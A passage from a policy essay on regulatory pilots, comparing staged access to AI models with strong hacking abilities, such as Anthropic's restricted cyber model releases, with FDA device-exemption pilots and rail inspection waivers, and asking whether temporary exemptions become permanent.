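In the programmes so far, a regulator relaxes a rule for a few users. Cybersecurity researchers have proposed an approach called differential access, in which AI developers choose who gets access first. The developer would promote low-risk tools as widely as possible. For riskier tools, it would check who the users are and limit what each can do. It would reserve the most dangerous tools for a few trusted defenders. For example, people who maintain widely used free software could get early access to an AI that finds security flaws, and repair the flaws before the public gets the AI.

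Supervised early use is an answer to Mussington's complaint that attackers adopt new tools on their own timetable while defenders wait. Anthropic tried a version of it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered a leap in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it restricted the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

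The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, about 15 percent of well-resourced attackers would have found a substitute in that time, so defenders would have kept most of their head start. But a defender benefits only if it repairs its systems in those weeks. A small hospital with no security staff gains nothing from its own early access and depends on its software suppliers to use theirs well.

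The restriction has since become a standing arrangement. In November, Anthropic released its next pair of models in two versions, one available to everyone with strong safeguards and one for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply. No law requires this, and the company decides who qualifies.

### When a pilot doesn't end

Critics of pilots fear that temporary exemptions will become permanent. Once patients rely on a product and companies earn money from it, regulators find it hard to withdraw it, even if the evidence never arrives.

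American device law offers two strong examples. When Congress set up the system in 1976, it let older types of high-risk device use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA required full applications. The FDA was still clearing high-risk devices that way three decades later. The agency also chose for decades not to enforce its rules on tests that laboratories design and use themselves. When it tried to end that exemption in 2024, laboratories sued, and a federal court struck down the new rule in March 2025. The court held that the FDA had no authority over such tests, so inertia wasn't the only problem. But the agency might have discovered this limit on its authority much earlier if it had tried to enforce its rules.

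TEMPO also relies on the FDA choosing not to enforce rules. Newberger thinks it would be "extraordinarily odd" to demand authorisation after Medicare has paid for a device and doctors have used it in their decisions. The FDA says on its website that it expects every participant to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot. The cap on participants helps, since a few dozen companies are easier to stop than a whole industry. Medicare can also remove organisations that fail its standards for quality, safety or outcomes.

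Some pilots do end. Precertification stopped without leaving an exemption behind, and the change plans became law with published conditions, as should happen after a successful pilot. The track waivers fall in between. They grew from a few routes to the whole country while the old inspection rule remained in place, but the FRA set stricter terms than the railways had requested, and its waivers normally expire after five years unless renewed.

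Requiring the company to act, rather than the regulator, is probably the most important safeguard. A railway has to go back to the FRA and make its case, with five years of inspection data to examine. Under TEMPO, the FDA would have to act against a product that patients already use. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes the company's data as helping with authorisation "when it decides to seek it". The FDA plans to discuss a timetable with each manufacturer, but its public list of participants doesn't give the dates.
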